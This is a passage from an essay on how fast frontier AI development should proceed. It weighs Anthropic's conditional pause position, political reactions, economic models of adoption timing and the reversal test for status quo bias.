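In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already argued for keeping options open. The company wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development so that society and safety research could keep up. It expected to slow or pause its own development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought pausing alone would achieve much less and would mainly put another company in front.

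Anthropic's position concerns both the pace of the whole field and the pace of one company. It would like the field to slow down if everyone can slow together. A company that refuses to slow down alone, but also thinks it shouldn't go faster, is the case the simple test was designed for, and it has to defend its present pace.

Amodei offers part of a defence when he says that a leading company can do more to make its rivals behave responsibly, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If so, the best pace for Anthropic could be intermediate, much as the forester's best harvest depended on the sawmill. But this does not show that the current pace is best. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic's pace nearly doubled in a year, so a defence of the present pace should explain what changed. Perhaps its rivals sped up as well. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or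 part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it gave up enough.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Promising to slow down only if the others do can help. Suppose slowing down is worth 10 to a company if its rivals match it and −15 if they don't, and there is a 50% chance that they will. Slowing first is worth 5 − 7.5 = −2.5. The conditional promise is worth 5, provided everyone can check whether the others have slowed down. If one in five of the rivals who appear to match the slowdown is secretly carrying on, the promise is worth only 2.5.

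A slowdown that depends on such promises therefore needs good verification. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that governments took decades to build the inspection systems and trust behind treaties such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It adds that a credible pause needs terms that specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Supporters of a pause who leave these out have not finished the first step, which is to state the claim in full.

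Anthropic also discusses a case close to the chip shortage in the double reversal test: a future in which AI progress stalls, perhaps because the supply of chips or electricity suddenly falls. It thinks a stall is unlikely but would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, and it worries more about futures in which progress continues. A general shortage would slow every company, so none would have to fear that its rivals would carry on. Anthropic's answer suggests that its reluctance to slow down on its own comes from competition rather than attachment to the present pace. To run the test in the other direction, we would have to ask whether Anthropic would also accept a sudden fall in chip prices.

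Governments have been less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and said that "whoever wins AI wins". An argument for keeping options open could support this position, because a country that falls behind may lose the chance to influence how others use AI. If leading is what matters, going faster is better, and someone who accepts this passes the simple test.

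But winning depends on the gap between countries, not on how fast either is moving. If the United States and China slowed down together, the country that is ahead could stay ahead. The argument about Eton and Oxford had a similar weakness. Wanting to win is a good reason to oppose slowing down alone, but a poor reason to oppose a joint slowdown that both countries can verify. An opponent of the joint plan needs another reason, such as the danger of cheating or the loss of benefits. Omission bias would also favour Trump's position, since progress continues if a government does nothing, but we can't tell from his remark alone whether it influenced him.

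The Chinese response raises the question of whose options a slowdown would preserve. Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei does support restricting China's access to advanced chips, and he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. That policy is defensible, but it keeps some choices open for one group of countries by taking choices away from another. Its supporters should say so rather than present it simply as keeping humanity's options open.

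### What the models of timing assume

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that whether people should slow a technology down while they learn about its dangers depends largely on how they learn. In his model, a planner who wants what is best for society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. AI brings a known benefit, but it may also do damage that outweighs it. The planner can discover the damage only through use. If AI is harmful and society adopts it at 60% of the maximum rate in the first period, there is a 60% chance that the harm will show up in that period.

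Gans describes an earlier model in which Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assumed that the planner learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses AI. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. Acemoglu and Lensman concluded that society should delay adopting AI to learn about its harms, especially if adoption might be irreversible.

An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 30. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Lab research has a 60% chance of finding the harm if there is one. Gans's payoffs then imply these best rates of adoption in the first period:

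| How the planner learns | Can adoption be undone? | Best first-period rate if the chance of harm is 25% | Best first-period rate if it is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using AI | No | 78% | 46% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

(These figures come directly from the payoffs, because one threshold printed in Gans's draft has a wrong sign and another overlooks the choice of never adopting AI.)

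If no learning is possible, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 25% adopts AI fully, and one who puts it at 35% avoids it altogether. If they can learn only through use and cannot undo adoption, the optimist slows down and the pessimist speeds up, so their policies become more alike. If they can learn in the lab and cannot undo adoption, both wait. Anyone who says "we should go slower because we are still learning" has to add that most of the learning can happen without wider use, or that wider use would be hard to reverse.

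Gans had in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he thinks resemble those of earlier information technology. Society survives them and can respond in the second period. We can infer little from his results about a disaster that would leave nobody able to respond. His results also concern how widely people use AI, and use can spread even while developers slow their work on more capable systems. Someone could therefore agree with Gans about encouraging wide use of today's models and with Amodei about slowing work on the next ones.

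Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow both kinds of learning at once. In their model, a firm can increase the scale of a technology but never reduce it. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about harm to others or gain more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the policy with the best worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and whichever of these preferences it has, is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator caps how much the technology may grow in each period and changes the cap as evidence arrives.

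The limit works partly because the firm would go slower than it allows only if the firm hoped to learn something by waiting. If the news is bad, the technology is then less advanced than it would otherwise have been, and everybody is better off. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the adaptive limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. They add that slower growth can give people time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it.

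This is strong theoretical support for the claim that going slower keeps options open, but the model has only one firm. If a less careful rival would take over whenever the firm slowed down, slowing down could leave society worse off. The model also does not support keeping the same pace for years whatever researchers discover, because the limit should rise after good news and fall after bad news.

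Both philosophers who proposed the reversal test have also written about timing. Bostrom often found that the best plan for people already alive was to advance quickly and then pause briefly. This fits Amodei's view that extra time is most useful when there are capable models to study, although he and Bostrom may disagree about how much danger to accept in reaching that point.

Ord argues that, over the whole of humanity's future, the value of advancing progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Suppose this year is worth 1 and humanity's last year would be worth 5. Moving all progress forward by a year means skipping a year like this one. If humanity would end on the same date anyway, it gains an extra year at the final level, for a net gain of 4. If the end also comes a year sooner, humanity loses 1.

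Slowing everything down by a year has the opposite effects, a loss of 4 or a gain of 1. In this example, advancing progress is better if the chance that it also brings the end forward is below 80%, slowing down is better if the chance is above 80%, and neither helps if it is exactly 80%. The example leaves out any effect of the pace on whether humanity survives, which is Amodei's main concern.

Neither Bostrom's result nor Ord's supports keeping the present pace of AI progress. This is not independent evidence that the reversal test works, because Bostrom and Ord devised the test.

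### What each side has to estimate

People who want a slower pace and people who want a faster one have to make the same four estimates.

People who argue that slower AI progress keeps options open must first estimate what researchers would learn in the added time. Some people who want a halt say that no plan is necessary, because someone whose house is on fire puts the fire out before deciding what to do next. This makes sense if they already know that the danger is great. But then they want to stop because of the danger, not for the chance to learn, so they aren't making the usual option-preservation argument.

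More capable AI may also help researchers learn faster. Anthropic asked AI agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and the scoring. But if such help improves, a year of safety research with better models could be worth several years without them. That is a reason to slow down later rather than now, provided the better models are safe enough to use.

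The next step is to estimate *whether a pause would end when it should*. Critics worry that a temporary restriction might become permanent, and point to the United States, where companies started very few new nuclear power stations for decades after regulation became stricter. A pause could also end too suddenly. If chips kept improving while nobody trained larger models, companies might make a big jump when the pause ended instead of taking smaller steps. A gradual slowdown would reduce this problem. People who want faster progress must similarly estimate whether anyone could slow AI down after discovering a serious danger.

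Both sides must also estimate the harm that waiting would do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about AI, a year's delay could mean another year of deaths. The people who die would lose the option of treatment, even though later patients would still have it. But a year's delay in AI may delay medicine by less than a year, and so do less harm than it seems. Anthropic notes that greater intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and laboratories may have more promising drugs than they can test.

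Finally, they need to estimate *whether others would continue* and how far ahead the leaders are. A company with a year's lead could stop for six months and still be first, if its rivals did not speed up or copy its work. Amodei admits that a leading company accelerates the field, so if the leader slowed down, its rivals might slow somewhat too, although those who oppose slowing down often treat the rivals' pace as fixed. People who want to speed up should also consider that their rivals may do the same, which would reduce the advantage and leave everyone with less time for testing.

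### Who passes the test

Amodei and anyone else who wants AI to progress more slowly than it does now pass the simple test, and so do those who want it to progress faster. Neither side should accuse the other of status quo bias merely for wanting a different pace.

Supporters of faster progress also have to say where they would stop. If a 10% increase in the pace would be good, we can ask whether another 10% would be too, and so on. They can answer "as fast as possible" only if they would accept no testing at all. Most of them would presumably stop before companies released systems that nobody had time to test. They then have to explain why that point is above the present pace, given that Amodei thinks developers have already passed it.

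The burden of justification falls on people who think that a slower pace and a faster one would both be worse than today's. Some Americans who told pollsters that AI was developing at about the right pace may hold this view. They can reasonably answer that slowing down would let less careful developers take the lead, and that speeding up would leave too little time for safety testing. Evidence could support both reasons.

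The first reason applies only if others would carry on. We can test whether it is the real reason by proposing a 5% slowdown that all developers would share and could verify. Someone who accepts this would prefer a slower pace, and opposes slowing down today only because nobody has arranged a shared slowdown. Anyone who refuses needs a reason other than less careful rivals. They might say that even a slightly slower pace would cause deaths by delaying medicines, but then a slightly faster pace would save lives. To defend today's pace, they would have to explain why safety testing can keep up with it but not with a pace 5% faster.

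The claim that the present pace keeps our options open may be a reason not to go faster, but anyone who also uses it to oppose a shared slowdown must name an option that the slowdown would take away. The chance to lead the field doesn't qualify, since the leaders would still be ahead. Opponents of the slowdown might instead argue that governments could never lift it once it had begun, but then they should say whether they would accept one that expired automatically after a year.
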